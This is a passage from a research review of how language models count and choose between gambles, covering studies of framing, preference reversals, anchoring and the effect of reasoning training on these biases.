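Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, studied counting in newer models by asking 205 of them to count identical items in a row. Each model whose limit they could measure was accurate up to some length, after which its accuracy collapsed. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond the limit, answers that were far off tended to be round numbers, whatever the true count was. This fits the derivation well, since common answers should become more likely as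 the evidence from the input weakens.

Other errors in the same experiment don't fit this prediction. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors, while its last digit stayed correct. A model that answers 256 instead of 356 has lost a hundred along the way rather than been drawn to a more familiar number.

The objective also fails to predict which wrong number a model will give. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight chat models, all trained by next-token prediction, to count the same lists of 3 to 15 items. Several Qwen models and the larger Gemma model tended to answer with a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. With lists of common words, one Qwen model was right every time for 10 items and 5% of the time for 11. OLMo favoured a few mid-range numbers, and Llama counted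 too low.

Ait Hou and colleagues also measured how often numbers appear in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix. This frequency correlated with accuracy at 0.66 overall, but at −0.12 for lists of eight or more items. Small numbers are common in text and short lists are easy to count, so the overall correlation may reflect little more than list length.

The base versions of two Qwen models already did better on even counts than on odd ones, and tuning widened the gap, from 47 to 77 percentage points in the larger model. This supports an origin in pretraining, but here later training amplified the error instead of masking it. OLMo's base model had no such gap. When the models answered wrongly, a simple statistical readout of their internal values could still recover the true count in 85 to 96% of cases. This makes a lack of computation a less likely explanation, although the network's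 last layers may not be able to use a count that researchers can extract. When Ait Hou and colleagues had three models list the items one by one before answering, all three came close to 100% accuracy.

### From ciphers to gambles

None of McCoy and colleagues' 11 tasks involves a choice between gambles. Ku and colleagues discuss the embers experiments alongside tests of the axioms of probability and choice, but the embers experiments start from what training rewards, while the axiom tests start from a standard of coherence. Connecting the two methods requires identifying which answer to a gamble is the more likely text, then predicting the model's choice from that.

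Option labels are a simple example. Suppose "1" is three times as likely as "2" to follow a question of this form, whatever the options are. If the two gambles are equally good, the model picks option 1 75% of the time. If its evaluation favours option 2 by 10 to 1, the odds become 10 to 3 and it picks option 2 77% of the time. The label should therefore matter most when the options are close in value, and less as one becomes clearly better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found a label bias that fits this pattern, since it disappeared once the two portfolios differed. The bias would count as an ember only if the favoured label were also the more likely text.

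A preference for labels could also produce the Allais pattern. If the safer gamble is listed first in both questions, a model that leans towards the first label will tend to pick A and C, which is consistent. If the riskier gamble is listed first in the second question only, the same lean produces A and D. The direction of the violation would then depend on the layout of the questions and would not be evidence about attitudes to risk. Testers can check for this by repeating each question with the order reversed.

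Round numbers should affect estimates more than choices. If a model is asked what sure sum is worth as much as a gamble, it might output 50 whether its other answers imply 47 or 53. Because these errors go in both directions, they would make its valuations inconsistent without making it consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking.

Next-token prediction might also contribute to anchoring, because a number that has just appeared in a text is more likely to appear again. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to report how many errors they had found. In one condition, the prompt gave a count that was two too high. The GPT and Claude models repeated this false count in 93 to 100% of their outputs, while the Gemini models never did. The experiment didn't vary how likely the number was as text, so it doesn't test the embers account directly. But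 if next-token prediction were enough to cause this kind of anchoring, the Gemini models should have shown it too.

The embers account can explain the Allais problem only if the model has a prior that favours A in the first question and D in the second. A tester could look for this prior by blanking out the prizes and probabilities in both questions and recording how likely a base model is to give each answer. If the account is right, the model should commit violations in the direction of those preferences when given the full questions, and the violations should shrink as the difference in value between the gambles grows.

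## Surveys of many models: do they err alike?

If next-token prediction makes every capable model choose inconsistently, models from different companies should make the same errors in the same direction. Testing this requires knowing how often each model chooses inconsistently and in which direction, and ideally how people answer the same questions. The best evidence that models err alike comes from questions that word the same outcomes as gains or as losses, in models that answer without a reasoning phase.

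### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four stories about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option keeps a third of what is at risk for certain, and the gamble keeps all of it or none. They wrote every story in both wordings, so "200 people are saved" became "400 people will die". The models made 11,519 choices at temperature 1, each in a new conversation with the options in random order. In some conditions, a model could first read up to four information cards about the options. These are the results without cards:

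| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

All six gaps run in the same direction as the one Tversky and Kahneman found in people, but their sizes differ a lot. Four models switched from mostly safe choices to mostly gambles when the wording changed, while GPT-4o and Gemini preferred the safe option under both wordings.

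These figures can also be used to separate errors by direction, which Puutio and Do's totals can't. If a model chooses the safe option with probability g under gain wording and l under loss wording, and the two answers are independent, it makes the typical human error (safe under gain wording, risky under loss wording) with probability g(1 − l) and the opposite error with probability (1 − g)l. For Gemini, these are roughly 29% and 2%. The total of 31% is close to the 33% that Puutio and Do report for framing. If the errors were noise around a fixed preference, the two kinds would be equally likely.

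Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original stories to 198 students. When the students decided after reading at most one card, their gap was 19 points in the same direction. We can't conclude that the models are more easily swayed than people, because the students saw each story in only one wording and always saw the gain stories first.

All six gaps were smaller with two cards of extra information than with none. Between two and four cards, the gap shrank further in four models but grew from 36 to 66 points in GPT-4o-mini and from 2 to 10 in Qwen3. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so some of the initial drop may have come from the cards pushing models towards the safe option rather than from a weaker response to wording.

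Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found that the direction of the framing effect can depend on the topic. He wrote new scenarios with three options of equal expected value and collected 2,550 decisions from five models, counting Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode as two. In a scenario about a championship match, the models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% in the gain version. In one about changing careers, all five moved the other way, choosing the safest option 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% in the gain version. When Payne gave two of the models only the numbers, without the stories, the framing effect disappeared.

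A general tendency to gamble on losses wouldn't reverse when the topic changes. Payne thinks the models learned from language how people treat risk in different situations, which is a version of the human-text explanation. But his largest effect may not be an error. The score is tied with two minutes left in the gain version of the match, while the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who wants the title has good reason to gamble only when far behind.

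The survey with the most models has a similar problem. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of the same vote, 20 times each. Voters who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die unless about half of all voters also choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the prompt opened with the voter's own survival, and in 68.8% when it described the outcome for the group. Every family chose B more often with the group description, by 10 percentage points for DeepSeek and 100 for Mistral.

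Wang and Zhang collected no human answers. A consistent voter also might not answer both prompts the same way. Someone who wants to save the others should choose B only if enough of them are likely to choose it too, and the other voters presumably read the same words. If the group wording makes them more likely to choose B, choosing B becomes more reasonable. The result is good evidence that models respond alike to a prompt, but weaker evidence that they share an irrational preference.

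### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Newer models show a clearer inconsistency, one that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in people in the 1970s. People often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask a higher price to sell the unlikely one. Suppose one gamble gives an 80% chance of 10 dollars and the other a 20% chance of 40 dollars. A person who prefers the first shouldn't be willing to sell it for less than the second.

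The preference-reversal experiment described earlier, in the discussion of mixed roles, tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It made 25,920 calls, covering 28 pairs of this kind and 8 pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. Each call asked for either a choice or a selling price, with no memory of the other calls. Each model got every question ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest, in each of three formats.

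Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the probability that a model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties counting half. Then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term is the rate of the human pattern, choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. The second is the rate of choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher. Random sampling can produce both patterns, as in the Allais problem. However the answers are paired, the disagreement must be at least |c − v|, which is zero when the model chooses the safer gamble as often as it prices it higher. With c at 0.8 and v at 0.35, the two terms add up to 59%, and the minimum is 45%.

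| Average over the four models, main format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

All four models became more consistent at the higher reasoning setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. At both settings, about four fifths of the inconsistencies ran in the human direction. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so a general inability to compare gambles doesn't explain the result.

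Psychologists have suggested that people focus on the probability when they choose and on the prize when they are asked for a price. Models may do the same, or they may have learned the reversal from the many published examples. The experiment had no human participants, so it supports the claim that the reversal has the same direction in models as in people, but not that it is similar in size.

### Preferences and beliefs

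Models look less alike across a wider range of questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 questions from research on people, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. They asked each model every question 100 times at temperature 0.5 and classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither. The models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much whether a model seems human-like depends on the question. The table gives the share of human-like answers from the main model in each family.

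| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains and gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Misjudging the weight of probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging gambles one at a time instead of together | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding unknown probabilities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
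| Reversing a choice as the rewards come closer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The only error that appeared in all four models was the dislike of unknown probabilities, which underlies the Ellsberg paradox. Puutio and Do also tested whether the models reversed their choices over time. GPT-4 answered rationally every time, and the other three almost never did.

In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same class, so these errors weren't random. Asking a question 100 times therefore gave little more information than asking it once. The number of different questions matters more, and only six were about preferences.

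The classification is stricter than expected utility theory requires. In the first question, people imagine receiving 1,000 dollars and then choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the second, they imagine receiving 2,000 and choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer 1,500 dollars for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Bini and colleagues count the sure option in both as rational and the gamble in both as neither rational nor human-like, although choosing the gamble both times is just as consistent.

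The models did much better on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. None of the four committed the conjunction fallacy or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Results varied even within a single bias. Of the three questions that tested whether a model ignores sample size, GPT-4 always failed one and Llama always failed another.

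Newer models answered preference questions more like humans than older models did, and they answered belief questions more rationally. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, while Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on ten. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same ways, but the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant. The size comparison is also somewhat unreliable because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 without giving GPT-4o's parameter count.

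Next-token prediction alone doesn't explain why preferences and beliefs moved in opposite directions. Bini and colleagues suggest that human raters pull the models' preferences towards their own, while more data and computing power help models answer belief questions correctly. They didn't test either idea. A simpler possibility is that textbooks agree on the right answer to a probability problem, whereas many people see nothing wrong with turning down a fair gamble.

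Bini and colleagues also ran a forecasting task with newly simulated data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each number in a series equals a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 20, the best forecast of the next is 8. People overestimate ρ and might forecast 14. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same error. The larger models forecast one step ahead fairly accurately but overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead. This is probably the survey's best evidence of a shared error, because it comes from three companies' models and doesn't depend on one famous question.

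On reasoning problems, older models often made mistakes that people don't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested mainly logic and probability, so their findings belong with the belief questions. Typical human mistakes made up 37% of Claude 2's wrong answers, the highest share among the seven models, and none of the largest Llama 2 model's. Google's Bard reasoned correctly but stated the wrong conclusion in 13% of its answers. These models date from 2023, and GPT-4 already gave correct answers with sound reasoning 69% of the time.

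The early Allais result also suggests that models don't share a bias. In *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, the GPT-3.5 variant reversed the usual human pattern (B and then C in the earlier table).

GPT-3.5 nevertheless did well on a different test of consistency. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had it divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its choices fitted some utility function better than human subjects' choices did. This is compatible with the Allais result, because choices can fit a utility function without satisfying the independence axiom.

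A single rationality score would hide these differences. On *Rationality Check!*, a benchmark covering six fields (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), larger models were more rational overall. That average combines reasoning problems, where Bini and colleagues also saw improvement, with preference questions, where they didn't. Zhou and colleagues report that some of the models' answers resembled people's and others were very different.

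### Do models reproduce people's choices?

If models simply imitate people, they should do so especially well when asked to. Liu et al. tested this with 9,831 pairs of gambles for which they already had human choices. They asked five models to predict which gamble a participant would choose. They also asked all the models except Claude 3 Opus to predict what share of participants would choose each gamble and, in a separate task, to make the choice themselves as a participant would.

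When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble of higher expected value. The correlation was 0.90 for its own choices as a participant and 0.48 for people's actual choices. The other models also predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, and even the small Llama 3 8B had a correlation of 0.57. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when Liu et al. asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

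When the models answered immediately, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.28 and GPT-4 Turbo's to 0.41, both below the human figure. But GPT-4 Turbo's errors differed from those typical of people, who distort probabilities but don't usually ignore them. Liu et al. compared 18 models of choice and found that the best account of GPT-4 Turbo's choices was a mixture, in which it sometimes used the stated probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them altogether.

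This is strong evidence against simple copying of people's choices, but weaker evidence against the influence of human text. Liu et al. point out that editing removes mistakes from books, articles and blog posts. They also found that GPT-4o's judgments of what someone's choice reveals about their preferences had a 0.97 correlation with people's judgments. The models had been post-trained, so we can't infer from the experiment what a base model would predict.

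Newer models aren't necessarily better at reproducing human errors. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1 came closest to reproducing people's biases and how those biases changed when the conversation became more demanding. GPT-5-mini predicted 58 to 67% of individual decisions correctly, but its predictions of how the biases would change had near-zero or negative correlations with the human data. If imitation became more faithful as models improved, GPT-5-mini should have matched the human data better than GPT-4.1 did.

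A prompt that describes human errors can nonetheless make a model's answers more human-like, even if it tells the model to avoid those errors. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on people's errors and told them to avoid those mistakes. On the three questions the summary covered, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The description of the errors seems to have influenced the models more than the instruction to avoid them, as in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment on loss aversion.

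### Famous problems and small changes in wording

Many surveys use problems that are decades old, and their usual answers appear throughout textbooks and websites. A model can fail by repeating the typical human answer or pass by repeating the textbook correction. Neither result shows how it would choose between unfamiliar gambles.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. This may be due to better reasoning, more exposure to the tests, or both. A survey that used only classic tests would show improvement in all three cases.

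In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read information cards, almost all of their remaining framing gap came from one scenario, an outbreak described in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe programme in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the story, which closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, or reacted to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test either explanation.

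The two versions of that story may not mean the same thing. "200 people are saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Payne cites research by Mandel in which the framing effect in people largely disappeared after accounting for how they interpreted such numbers. If people read it as "at least 200", the safe programme is better in the gain version, and a person who switches between versions isn't inconsistent.

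In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording changed the framing gap without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, though they should have made no difference. A tester who used only one wording could easily rank the models in the wrong order. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, since the gap appeared in all six models under both assignments of topics to wordings.

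### What the shared errors have in common

Researchers who find similar errors across models tend to explain the similarity differently. Payne attributes it to language, Bini and colleagues suspect human raters, and Puutio and Do blame the training objective. *CogBias* (2026) attributes it to architecture, because four groups of biases ranked in the same order in three models. That inference is especially weak because each group had its own scale, so the shared ranking may come from the scales. *CogBias* warns against comparing bias sizes across groups. None of these studies varied its proposed cause to see whether the similarity disappeared.

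Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. If the answers of n models have an average correlation of r because the models share training text or tuning, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) unrelated models. If r is 0.5, Wang and Zhang's 82 models are equivalent to about two unrelated models, and adding more wouldn't raise that number above two. Researchers would instead need models that differ in the suspected cause.

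Models' error rates also vary widely. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an earlier survey of eight biases in which 18% to 57% of answers were biased.

Of the rules Puutio and Do tested, framing invariance has the strongest evidence of being a shared weakness. Conversational models from several companies lean the same way people do when choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found this sensitivity to framing in conversational models but little of it in reasoning models, so not every capable model shares the weakness. Choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher is a better candidate for an error that persists despite reasoning, but the evidence comes from one experiment on four models.

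The models differ on time consistency, or at least the older ones do. Independence had the highest violation rate in Puutio and Do's results, but the evidence that models err in the same direction is weakest there. GPT-3.5 reversed the human pattern, GPT-4 showed no violation, and none of Bini and colleagues' four main models misjudged probabilities the way people do. Any explanation based on next-token prediction therefore has to account for why models respond alike to gain and loss wording but don't share the Allais pattern.

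## Matched comparisons: does training for reasoning, or more reasoning, remove the errors?

Some developers build a reasoning model and a conversational model from the same pretrained base. If only the conversational model makes a certain error, then next-token prediction in pretraining isn't enough for that error to persist, though the error may still have originated there. With some other models, the user can switch the reasoning phase on and off, which changes how much the model writes but not its weights. This separates the effect of training from the effect of extra writing, which the comparison of GPT-4 with o1 couldn't do.

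### Three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Every pair also came in a version where the amounts were losses. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation. These variations produced 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times at temperature 1. The researchers also collected choices between the same gambles from 360 people in the United States.

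Each model's score was the correlation between how often it chose a given option in each question and the choices of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this payoff maximiser. The leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5, and people were at 0.14. Neither kind of model chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with people's.

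A consistent but risk-averse chooser could also have a low correlation with the payoff maximiser, so the effect of order is better evidence of error. Swapping two options doesn't change what they are worth, yet it strongly affected the conversational models' choices and hardly affected the reasoning models'. Order alone could produce much of the gap in correlation. A model that took the better option whenever one of the amounts was certain, and otherwise took whichever option came first, would have a correlation of 0.33 with the payoff maximiser, whatever its attitude to risk. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation, since even the conversational models mostly repeated their answers when given the same prompt again.

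Ge and colleagues' finding that framing mainly affects conversational models is harder to interpret, because they compared two different outcomes, winning 3,500 and losing 3,500, rather than one outcome described in two ways. A model gets the highest consistency score if it reverses its choice when the gains become losses, as a payoff maximiser does. A cautious person might prefer a sure 3,500 to an 80% chance of 5,000, whether the amounts are gains or losses. Both choices fit a single utility function that flattens as money increases, but together they would get the lowest possible score. The result is therefore weak evidence about framing invariance.

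### What differs within the pairs

Three of the comparisons are between open models from the same family: two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, two of Qwen3-30B and two of Olmo-3-7B. In each case one version had training for mathematical reasoning. To describe the difference, Ge and colleagues fitted a formula with four parameters to the choices. An amount x has the value x^σ, with a minus sign for losses, and a probability p has the weight

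w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

These give each option a total value u. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d·[u(A) − u(B)]))

where d measures decisiveness. When d is zero, the choice is a coin toss, and as d grows, the model almost always picks the option with the higher u. Ge and colleagues fitted d separately for gains and losses, and kept it between 0.01 and 1,000.

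| Model | Decisiveness with stated probabilities (gains / losses) | Decisiveness with histories (gains / losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

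When the probabilities were stated, the reasoning version was more decisive in every pair. According to the fit, the conversational Qwen models chose between losses almost at random, as people did, but their reasoning counterparts didn't.

The parameters for attitude to risk are much less informative. The fitted σ and γ are 0.87 and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, and 1.33 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Taken literally, each additional dollar is worth less than the last to GPT-5.1 and more than the last to Olmo. But under both sets of parameters, the option with the higher average payoff is worth more in all three pairs. The 80% chance of 5,000 is worth about 0.5% more than the sure 3,500 with GPT-5.1's parameters and about 32% more with Olmo's. Three pairs are too few to tell these attitudes apart. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't even include the estimate of 0.87. Ge and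 colleagues warn against reading the fitted numbers as precise estimates.

Every model chose less like the payoff maximiser when it was shown histories of payoffs instead of stated gambles. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. People chose more like the payoff maximiser when shown histories. One possible reason the models did worse is that a stated gamble takes a single multiplication to evaluate, whereas a history takes up to 100 additions. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so running out of context isn't the reason. Training for reasoning made some open models choose well between stated gambles but not from histories.

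Most models came closer to the payoff maximiser when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often made them less rational than asking for one sentence. This is a poor test of extra reasoning because Ge and colleagues didn't control whether the answer or the explanation came first. The prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could write the letter first, and nothing it wrote afterwards could improve the choice.

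### Where the Olmo models diverge

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its open model Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. Each version is first fine-tuned on example answers, then preference-tuned, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Ge and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions after every stage. The table again gives decisiveness for gains and losses.

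| After this stage | Think, stated probabilities | Instruct, stated probabilities | Think, histories | Instruct, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 1,000 / 509 | 309 / 130 | 21.7 / 10.6 | 1.41 / 0.01 |
| Preference tuning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 320 / 142 | 1,000 / 824 | 2.86 / 0.07 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 466 | 4.80 / 1.29 |

With stated probabilities, the two versions already differ after the first stage, and neither later stage has a systematic effect. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that the example answers are the main source of the difference. There is some reason to doubt this for histories, because in their own results the Think version became far more decisive after preference tuning. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Think model also became more decisive at that stage, though it was more decisive to begin with.

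If the suggestion is right, it weakens the claim that the training objective causes the errors. Fine-tuning on example answers is still next-token prediction, so further training on the same objective, using worked reasoning, would have been enough to produce a model that almost always chooses the option with the highest average payoff. A defender of the claim could reply that the examples taught the model to write out its working, and that the errors would return if it had to answer at once. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether they would.

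The order of training complicates the comparison further. According to their appendix, the Instruct version starts from the Think version's weights after its first stage, not directly from the base model. Olmo's developers therefore took a model that already chose by payoff and trained it into a conversational model that did so less reliably. The masked tendency might have come back, or the model could equally have learned a new habit from the conversational examples. The base model's choices would help distinguish these explanations, but Ge and colleagues tested only tuned models. The Qwen pairs can't settle the question either, since there are no intermediate versions to show where they diverged.

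These results count against the strongest version of the claim, that every capable model trained by next-token prediction will make these errors. GPT-5.1 and the Olmo Think models went through that training and chose almost perfectly by payoff when they were given the probabilities. Pretraining may still have produced errors that later training removed, so the results don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. None of the three pairs forms an Allais problem, though, so we can't conclude that reasoning models satisfy independence in general.

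### More reasoning on management problems

Kraishan got a very different result in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which used 30 short management problems from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing project because of what one has already put into it), availability (judging something likely because examples come easily to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

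Each problem had a control version and one altered to provoke the bias, and the model answered both on a scale of 7 or 11 points. The score was

s = k·(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the scale, and μ_T and μ_C are the average answers to the altered and control versions. The factor k is 1 or −1, which makes s positive when the answer moves the way people's answers do. On an 11-point scale, a shift of two points in the human direction gives a score of 0.2.

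Kraishan compared reasoning with no reasoning in four families, making 12,350 calls to seven models. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison used the same weights with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking model always reason, so each was compared with a conversational model from the same family. In all four families, the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger with reasoning. Across families, the difference was 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157), which is compatible with no difference. The average shift without reasoning was about 0.25 in most families, so the interval makes a substantial reduction on these problems unlikely.

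Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shift either. Kraishan set ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and counted the tokens each model actually used. Claude used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens, respectively. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at every setting because the service converted all three ceilings to the same level of effort, so comparing its bias across the ceilings doesn't test the effect of longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest ceiling.

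The direction of the shifts is more surprising than their size.

| Bias | Average score | Statistically reliable after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | −0.035 | No |

Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as it shifts people's. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation had the opposite effect in all seven models, but with five problems per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable.

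A model that had only copied people's biases from its training text should be biased in the same direction as people, so these reversals count against that explanation. They give little support to the explanation based on the training objective, because nobody has derived them from log loss. Kraishan suggests that preference tuning may have overcorrected the models' biases, but didn't test this. The reversed framing effect also conflicts with Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, in which six conversational models all showed framing effects in the same direction as people. Those models chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, so the agreement with people may be specific to that kind of question.

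### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 appear in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 chose almost entirely by payoff in one study and was no less biased than its conversational counterpart in the other, so the results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models.

A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated probabilities, and once it has, the order of the options no longer affects its choice. There is no such calculation for how far to trust a supplier, and a longer chain of reasoning may only elaborate on the model's first impression. The preference-reversal experiment fits this explanation, since a higher reasoning setting made the same models more consistent about gambles.

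The scores also measure different things. Kraishan notes that an agent that maximises expected value would show the same reversal of loss aversion on those problems. Training that makes a model choose by payoff would therefore count as an improvement for Ge and colleagues but as a larger bias for Kraishan. This could matter a good deal, because the loss-aversion problems contribute roughly a third of the average shift. Kraishan treats the two versions of each loss-aversion problem as equivalent for the decision, but if an agent that maximises expected value would answer them differently, they aren't equivalent, and the shift may not be an error.

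Kraishan tested only a limited range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens, which may be too few to reconsider a first impression, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any problem. Kraishan also used few problems per bias, and so could easily have missed a modest benefit of reasoning for a single bias. The result for escalation, for example, went in the same direction in all seven models but was not statistically significant after correction. An earlier survey by Knipper and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, did find such a benefit. DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

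### The dispute over anchoring

Anchoring is a useful test because a model can't correct it by calculating. If neither the user nor the model has the correct length of a river, more careful arithmetic doesn't help. Studies of whether reasoning reduces anchoring conflict.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found less anchoring in reasoning models. They wrote 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number and then made its own estimate. Their measure for these questions was

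anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors for a river are 5,000 and 500 kilometres, and the median estimates are 3,500 and 1,700. The index is 1,800/4,500, or 0.4, at the lower end of the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6. The other 40 questions each came with an irrelevant statement, such as one about a number on a slot machine before a question about a pelican's weight.

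Qwen3's thinking model showed clear anchoring on 22% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, while nine other models ranged from 27% to 61%. This gap is limited evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring. GPT-4o was at 27%, and most of the models with high rates were small. On slot-machine questions, GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, at 13% against 15%. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3 each question only 30 times instead of 100 to save money. A question counted as anchored only if the effect was statistically significant, so the smaller sample made a low rate more likely. They also didn't compare either reasoning model with a conversational model from the same family.

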